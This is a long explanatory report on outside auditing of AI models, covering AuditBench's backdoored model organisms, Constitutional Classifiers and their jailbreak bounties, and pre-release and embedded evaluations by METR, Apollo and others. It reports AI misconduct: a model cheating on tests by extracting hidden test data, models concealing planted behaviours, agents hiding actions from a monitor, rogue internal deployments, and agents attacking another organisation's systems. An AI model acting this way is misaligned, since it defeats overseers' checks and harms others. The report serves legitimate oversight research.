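The three best tools do not need activations, but they do require control over the conversation format, which a public chat window does not give. White-box access may still be useful. Unlike the agent in the 2025 game, the agent in AuditBench could not search the training data. Scaffolded text completion may partly make up for that missing access, because a model trained on documents tends to write similar documents when it continues plain text. The tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits of document-trained models but helped much less with the others.

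All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted flaw and the auditing agent gets ten guesses, so the score measures how often the agent finds a flaw but not how often it would report one in a clean model.

The models are also useful to the university team with the deception probe, because each one denies having a behaviour that it demonstrably has. If the model knows about the behaviour, the denial is a lie, and the team doesn't need anyone to label it. Sheshadri and colleagues think the models do know, because many confessed before the concealment training. The evidence is weaker for the conversation-trained models, most of which did not confess reliably even then.

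### Why a good tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They ran each tool on a fixed set of prompts, and a model judged whether the output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent. The team called this the tool-to-agent gap and found several causes for it.

Agents never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When agents had prefilling, they often started the model's answer with words the model would probably have chosen anyway. The scaffolded versions helped because they used these tools for the agent.

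Tools could also distract the agent. With Petri's summaries, it identified the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it identified the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone. Agents that read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions, and many of those questions followed up on possible flaws raised in the summaries. Honesty steering was worse because steered models often claimed faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

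Agents did not always guess correctly even when they had good evidence. One model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. On the model that cheats on programming problems, a sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming tasks, but the agents responded with generic coding questions and never tested for cheating.

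A sparse autoencoder also helped the agent recognise one model's bias against AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, because features about AI governance helped it choose what to ask about. The team had tuned its tools on 12 models, including this one, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

The probe team should therefore expect two different scores. Its probe might separate lies from honest answers almost perfectly and still be of little use to an auditor who does not know which questions to ask. The gap also depends on the auditor, since a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might use the same tools better.

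### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, provide the main evidence. They took 33 model organisms and compared each with the model it was made from. Both models read the first few words of 10,000 random web texts, which had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. For each of the first five token positions *j*, the team averaged the difference between the two models' activations in a middle layer:

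δ*ⱼ* = average of (*h* after planting − *h* before planting)

The researchers could read the planted topic from this average difference, which should contain little of interest if the planting had affected only the relevant topics. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". When they added the difference to the activations as the model wrote, it produced text resembling its training data. An agent with this information was more than twice as good at naming the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at naming the details.

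Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can do better in training by favouring cakes in every context. Ordinary training covers many subjects, so it would not leave such a uniform trace. If the probe team trains a probe to tell flawed models from clean ones, the probe might therefore learn to detect narrow training instead of deception.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, although the model sometimes learned the planted behaviour less well as a result. AuditBench's conversation-trained models already include such a mixture. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may still be easier to audit than models whose flaws emerged more diffusely. They advise varying the training, since nobody knows which recipe comes closest to a future production model, and distrusting any tool that works on only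 one kind. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't show that any of the four kinds of training produces flaws that resemble natural ones. The low success rates don't show this either, because none of the tools compared a model with its original. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* has since used AuditBench to test two methods that make this comparison. It reports that one of them isolates the planted behaviour by keeping only the strongest direction in the change to the weights.

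Szablewski and colleagues came closest to comparing planted flaws with natural ones. They used OLMo 2, a small open model with public training data, so they could repeat part of its original training with a quirk worked into the data. The quirks were harmless: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They then planted the same quirks by the usual methods, after the original training, and adjusted the training so that the different versions showed each quirk about equally often. They also made versions based on Google's Gemma 3.

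The quirks from the repeated training were usually among the hardest to find. Activation oracles identified them in 10.8% of cases, against 41.1% for all the directly trained models. Quirks that a model had picked up by imitating another model organism's answers were also hard to find, at 16.3%. This supports the objection, but the models had only about one billion weights, and the quirks were benign and still planted deliberately. Szablewski and colleagues also found that mixing in unrelated data was a less dependable remedy than Minder and colleagues had suggested. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two, and made no difference in four.

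Planting can also make a flaw harder to find, because it may damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden decision rule. These models scored 85.7% as high as the original model on a test of conversation and 46.7% as high on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. Wang and colleagues retrained them with a gentler method, which largely repaired the damage. The logit lens also tended to become better at revealing the rule where general abilities recovered most. Similarly, they found that in 19 of the OLMo models, the logit lens revealed more about a model's quirk the closer the model was to its original in general ability.

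Their remedy is to blend the weights of the flawed model with those of the original:

*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*₀ + *q W*₁

*W*₀ are the original weights and *W*₁ are the weights after planting. The flaw is at full strength at *q* = 1 and absent at *q* = 0. The researcher looks for a value of *q* in between at which the model still shows the flaw but otherwise behaves normally.

Damage also complicates comparisons with production models. In Anthropic's sabotage test, even the benign variants behaved worse than the production version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Treutlein and colleagues note that if the benign variants had behaved as well as the production model, the misalignment scores alone would have been enough to identify every saboteur. An auditor could then have succeeded by spotting damaged models without understanding what was wrong with them.

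The direction of the error is therefore uncertain. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform does not have to reason about it in writing, which removes a clue that a natural case might offer. A 58% success rate on AuditBench does not mean that the same tool would find 58% of the flaws in a production model. The rankings of tools are more informative, but only where they hold across several ways of planting the flaw, and in AuditBench they often did not.

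### A testbed without a host

Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench's models, agent and code in March 2026, saying that the lack of a standard testbed had held the field back. The team came from Anthropic, its fellowship programme, the research training programme MATS and the University of Freiburg. Anyone can download the models without applying, test any method on them and publish the result. Taylor and colleagues released their models in the same way, as did Szablewski and colleagues.

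Users have to provide their own hardware. Each 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes, too much for a typical single GPU. Smaller groups can use a second set based on Qwen 3 14B, which needs about 28 gigabytes per model. A service like NDIF could in principle host the larger models for everyone.

The lack of an operator matters more when a model turns out to be faulty. After training the first versions, Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for unintended behaviour. In about a fifth of them, the model finished its answer and then wrote the user's reply as well. Nearly all of these came from KTO models, because the training data contained users' messages where the assistant's answers should have been. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. A host could have replaced the faulty models for every user at once. When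 users download the models, old copies stay in circulation, so two papers that report a score on AuditBench may have tested different models.

The answers are also public, because the AuditBench paper lists all 14 behaviours. Human auditors who have read it can no longer take the test blind, and the paper may be in the training data of newer AI agents. Developers can also tune a tool until it finds these flaws. An operator could prevent both problems by periodically planting new flaws and keeping them private until auditors had submitted their guesses. That would take permanent staff and ongoing funding, which a one-time release does not need.

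## Separate copies served by the developer to outside testers

Outsiders can test a closed model if its developer runs a separate copy for them. Anthropic has used such copies to let hundreds of people attack a new safeguard. Several companies also give selected evaluators access to a copy of a new model before release.

### A filter on each side of the model

Anthropic's safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers, is meant to stop a model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes it as two language models that guard a third. The input classifier blocks the user's message if it looks harmful. After each token of the answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore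 read the answer as it is written instead of waiting for a check at the end.

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to acquire restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes questions and answers for each category. The team then translates and rephrases them, and disguises some as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). To cover a new danger, the team edits the list and generates new training data.

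The output classifier has to judge an answer before it has seen all of it. For an answer of *T* tokens with the label *y* (harmful or harmless), training minimises

L = λ L_text + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*(*t*₁ … *tₖ*)), summed over *k* = 1 to *T*

*p* is the classifier's estimate after *k* tokens, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the true label. The sum trains the classifier to predict the final verdict from every partial answer. L_text is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets its weight. During training, the team gradually replaces the current estimate with the highest estimate so far, because once the classifier is in use, a single high estimate permanently stops the answer.

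### The bounty

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and counted 183 as active, which required sending at least 15 queries and being blocked by the classifiers at least three times. These participants attacked a copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet over two months. The team estimates from usage logs that they spent 4,720 hours doing so (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on participants' own reports of their hours.

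The participants received ten forbidden questions and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. A model graded each answer against a checklist of facts taken from an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. Participants knew how the safeguard was built, and for most of the programme they could try again after learning which of their answers had passed. They could earn up to $15,000 for a successful report.

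None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. Nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. The best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, so these figures may overstate how much useful information the testers obtained.

One report seemed to pass all ten questions, but this happened because a fault in the serving software let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifiers. That is reasonable in a test of the method, but someone trying to build a weapon could use the leaked text whichever part had failed. A test that scored the classifiers on stored conversations would have missed the fault.

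The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. Anthropic could hardly have released it to customers, so a separate copy was the only practical place to test it. The high refusal rate also makes the result less impressive, since a filter that blocks nearly half of all traffic should be hard to get past.

The team then built a less strict version that used less compute and covered only chemical weapons. On 10,000 automatically generated attacks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It increased compute use by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. The bounty participants had never attacked the improved version, so the evidence that the safeguard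 was hard to break came from a different system than the evidence that it was practical to run.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers meant to block chemical weapons content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and sent more than 300,000 messages. A chart on the same page shows that 339 people passed the first of the eight questions, so the participant count probably excludes those who didn't.

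Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000. Anthropic had announced cash prizes only on the third day, so weaker incentives at the start may partly explain why nobody succeeded sooner.

The demonstration did not show why attackers succeeded this time. The filter was probably less strict than the prototype, but there were also fewer questions, more participants and an automatic grader that immediately told people whether an answer had passed. A real attacker would have no such grader and might have to try the instructions to find out whether they worked. The grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question, but Anthropic found that rerunning it would have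 changed only 0.26% of all outcomes.

Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On its live service, it could have watched for users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and updated them once it found a weakness. The unchanged copy gave every participant the same target, as a shared testbed should, but it also made the safeguard easier to beat than it might have been on the live service.

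### What changed in 2026

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to get past but cost 50% more to run, so the team added a cheap first stage. In the final system, a probe on the guarded model's activations checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

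*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. It costs almost nothing because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

This is close to what the university team wants to try, although Anthropic's probe detects weapons-related content instead of deception. It reads every layer, and its training averages the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not raise an alarm. On about 7,000 stored attacks, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the Haiku classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. The university team could not learn this on NDIF because, unlike Anthropic, it would not have the model, the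 filters and the traffic in one place.

The table compares the four systems in the paper. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
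| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% of the computing needed to run the model, which is a clear saving. The gain in security is less certain. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, they would have found between three and four, so the difference could be luck. The guarded model also differed between some of the tests, and the team changed the questions and rewards as testing went on.

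No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Bounty participants had also failed to find one for the two-stage system without a probe, but experts working outside the bounty later found one with considerable effort and automated tools. Whether an attack fails therefore depends as much on the attackers as on the safeguard.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, which refused 0.38% in 2025. The rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% refused by the older design as rebuilt for the 2026 paper. Cunningham and colleagues measured the final system's rate in a month-long shadow deployment, which normally means a filter scores real conversations without acting on its scores.

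The refusal rates also show that public data can be a poor guide to production traffic. The team had set the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. On Anthropic's own traffic, both refused a smaller share than that, and one refused almost twice as often as the other. A university team with only WildChat could not have detected this difference.

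### What OpenAI supplies before a release

Anthropic opened its demonstration to everyone because it wanted as many attackers as possible. Evaluators who test a new model before its release work under closer control. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists what the company provides:

- early checkpoints of the model, and some of OpenAI's own test results;
- versions with fewer safeguards, so that testers in cybersecurity and biology can compare results with the safeguards on and off;
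- the model's written reasoning, known as reasoning traces;
- "zero-data retention" where testers need it, which means that OpenAI does not store their prompts and the model's answers.

Limits on storage help keep the test questions out of the developer's next round of training. By default, however, testers get a model that is public or ready for release, and OpenAI decides when a test requires more than that.

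OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which reasoning traces gave testers information that the model's answers did not. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with none in a control condition.

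The playbook recommends that evaluators state which of three claims they are testing: what a model can do at its best, how well a safeguard holds, or how two models compare. Each claim needs a different harness, OpenAI's word for the scaffolding around a model. A comparison needs the same harness, or the same fixed set of harnesses, for both models. A safeguard test should use the strongest attack the assumed adversary could carry out, and the report should state which safeguards were on and how much effort the testers put in.

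The token budget can change a test's result considerably. When the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models for the British government, raised the budget in a test of hacking skills from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. Testers on a slow or capped connection may therefore underestimate a model's abilities.

OpenAI also asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its own program for coding agents. This brings the test closer to what customers use, but it also makes part of the outside test depend on the developer's software and advice.

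### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and published its findings in June 2026. It received API access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), along with the raw reasoning traces, a guide to setting up Codex, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks (METR, 2026). This access, which did not include activations, comes close to the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' three levels.

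METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In some cases, for instance, it extracted information about hidden tests instead of solving the task. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these runs:

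| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The independent evaluation therefore relied partly on the developer's evidence.

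The terms also limited METR's independence. It signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it says it changed none of its conclusions in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

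### How long testers get

METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol does not include the length of the testing. For some other models, the developer or the tester has published it. The blogger miclchen collected these published durations in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with an AI model's help and only spot-checked them, so some may be wrong.

| Model | Release | Tester | Time for testing |
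|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
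| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days (four weeks) of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. No testing period in the table reaches that length. GPT-5 came closest. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release, and spent three weeks on the evaluation. All five later entries are shorter than GPT-5's. Many other models have no published figure, so the table may not represent the whole industry.

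Lack of time can prevent an assessment. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, with the launch set for 5 February. It expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment.

The shared, rate-limited connections that testers described to Axios further limit how much testing they can do in a short period. To run 163,000 test conversations on a new model in eight days, roughly the size of Hollinsworth and colleagues' collection, the university team would have to complete about 14 a minute, day and night.

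Some of the same testers said in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said such problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should not wait until just before a release, because a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests.

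### The government as a tester

The US government obtains copies in much the same way. Its main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024 and renegotiated them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models.

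Developers often give the Center versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other parts of government can take part. A university or private evaluator could not easily do classified testing, and writing or grading some tests of weapons knowledge requires secret information.

The Center is otherwise in a similar position to METR. Its agreements are voluntary, and Tom's Hardware notes that it has no permanent legal standing. The announcement describes sharing information and encouraging "voluntary product improvements", but mentions no power to delay a release and no duty to publish results.

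The public has even less information about a second federal scheme. In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing how well models can hack. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later found that the White House had not released the document. Researchers therefore cannot repeat the tests elsewhere or check whether they are sound.

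A government tester also has to be independent of its own government. By November 2026, the Center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

### What the developer still decides

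Developers choose which version outsiders test. An early checkpoint leaves more time to fix problems, but the company may train the model further before release. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, for example, so its results did not automatically apply to the released model. Developers also decide how long testing lasts, and they can end access on release day, when other researchers might want to repeat the work.

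The tests that outsiders can run depend on what access the copy gives them. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible to see what a malicious user might achieve. It asked outside assessors to review these experiments instead of running their own, because few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment. OpenAI changed the experiments in response to the assessors' comments and published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations.

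OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline payment. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and free use of their models. A company that disliked a report could withdraw both without breaking any promise about pay.

Developers can keep control over what testers publish even after a model's release. Contract excerpts published by OpenAI require testers to submit their research for written approval, and they classify the outputs of any model version unavailable to the public as confidential. Under this wording, results from a version without safeguards would stay confidential even after the main model came out, because OpenAI does not release that version. Another excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.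 Developers also summarize outside work in their system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, has sections on tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research.

These copies are mostly built for attacking or measuring what the developer has made, which is the most important limit for a team with its own safety method. Participants in Anthropic's bounty could try to defeat its classifiers, but they could not substitute their own and compare the two. With the access METR had, the university team could monitor the model's text but could not attach its probe. METR sees a related limit in its own work. If future models show fewer signs of misbehaviour, they may have improved or they may have learned to evade the company's monitoring. METR argues that evaluators cannot tell which from an ordinary pre-release test, because that requires deep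 access to the company's internal systems.

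## Outside assessors working inside the companies

Some companies have begun to give outside evaluators the deeper access that METR asked for. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access to internal models, records or staff. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to host embedded assessors after the companies' agents had got into other organisations' systems.

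### One procedure at four companies

METR had tried a related approach earlier that year. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, it assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment" at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR wanted to know whether the agents working inside these companies could start one, and whether it would survive the companies' security and monitoring.

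Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw written reasoning, and non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR ran its own tests and sorted the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. It expected that to change within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

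METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. No company had the right to approve the public report, which gave METR more independence, but only in this exercise. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol a month later, OpenAI's staff again had to approve the text.

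The companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing fact highly relevant to its conclusions. Until they approved the use of their information, they could withdraw without any announcement, so a reader who sees four companies in the report cannot tell whether a fifth took part and withdrew.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. So the public cannot use the results to rank the four companies, even though all of them went through the same procedure.

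The exercise covered whole companies instead of single models, and METR did not time it to a model release. It could therefore include models that no customer had used, which a test of a release candidate would miss.

### First visits to OpenAI

That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the review ran from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the computers the researchers used never left the building.

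The evaluators' findings included a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

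Two METR researchers and one from Redwood also investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They had six days on site over three visits, Mother Jones reported. Beyond redactions, the researchers made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their account after feedback from OpenAI, according to METR (2026). They did not see OpenAI's own report on the attack before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

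In September, Anthropic said it would give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" too.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that OpenAI and other AI companies had signed in September.

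| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, some researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed | Checkpoints from that run, records of what the model did in training and tests, monitoring records |
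| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, documents that argue for a model's safety |
| Goodfire | Use its interpretability platform to monitor and debug training runs | Internal models and systems, at a depth that OpenAI has not specified |

METR's first phase covers one run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on another test of the monitoring system, but not on its scope. Apollo's team is to stay for four months and Transluce's for six weeks.

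Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the practical terms. The six-week pilot was due to begin in early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing, devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team can run some of its own tools and tests on the models. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

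If the two sides disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete report, but the public version will be shorter because OpenAI can ask for redactions and Transluce is not allowed to publish results on models that exist only inside the company. OpenAI's older contracts had the same rule about internal models, and Transluce will study at least one such model.

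Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. OpenAI expects it to last about eight weeks and to include information on how test results influence model release decisions.

Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. The newsletter thezvi compares this to contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Helping to improve a training run is useful safety work, but it is a different job from telling the public whether the run went wrong.

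### Apollo's terms in detail

Apollo will send six people. They are looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment and control mechanisms or those of its successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) breaks the question into four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
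2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring it out.
3. No model attempted it while working inside the company.
4. Someone would detect the reasoning behind it.

To check the claim about training, Apollo needs to know what OpenAI rewarded. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo will get code, datasets and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including rewards and any reasoning traces. It can also query checkpoints from the middle of training. To check the claim about internal use, it needs records of what models did for OpenAI's staff.

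Finding no subversion in the internal records is good evidence that no model attempted it only if the monitors would have caught an attempt. The claim about internal use is therefore no stronger than the claim about detection, and neither can be proved outright. One clear case would refute the claim that no model attempted subversion. If the assessors find none, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they looked and how much they saw.

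Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. The rules for both, as thezvi and UA.News describe them, are as follows.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it would make the company look bad.

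OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the reports, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but cannot object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, but Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it by other means.

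Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could check the monitor's records for a gap and publish any it found. If it has no access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation confirming the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that it had asked for an attestation and not received one, and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not publish what the engineer had said.

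Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential. This right is an improvement on the summer exercise, in which METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions on their own authority. Apollo's explanation would show that something was missing, and perhaps how much it mattered. But intellectual property is a broad ground for withholding, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI was protecting a trade secret or avoiding embarrassment.

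### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the evaluators are to observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

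By mid-October, Anthropic was giving six METR researchers employee-level access, according to comments from security specialists in Global Security Mag. Since METR refuses payment for risk assessments, it presumably pays its own staff for this work. METR had worked inside Anthropic before, in an exercise that a member of Anthropic's staff initiated. It attacked the company's systems for monitoring internal agents and published the results in March 2026.

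METR also still does ordinary reviews of Anthropic's models. For Claude Opus 5.5, it assessed only whether the model could speed up AI research, not whether it follows its developer's intentions. Anthropic paid nothing for the review and could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

### What critics object to

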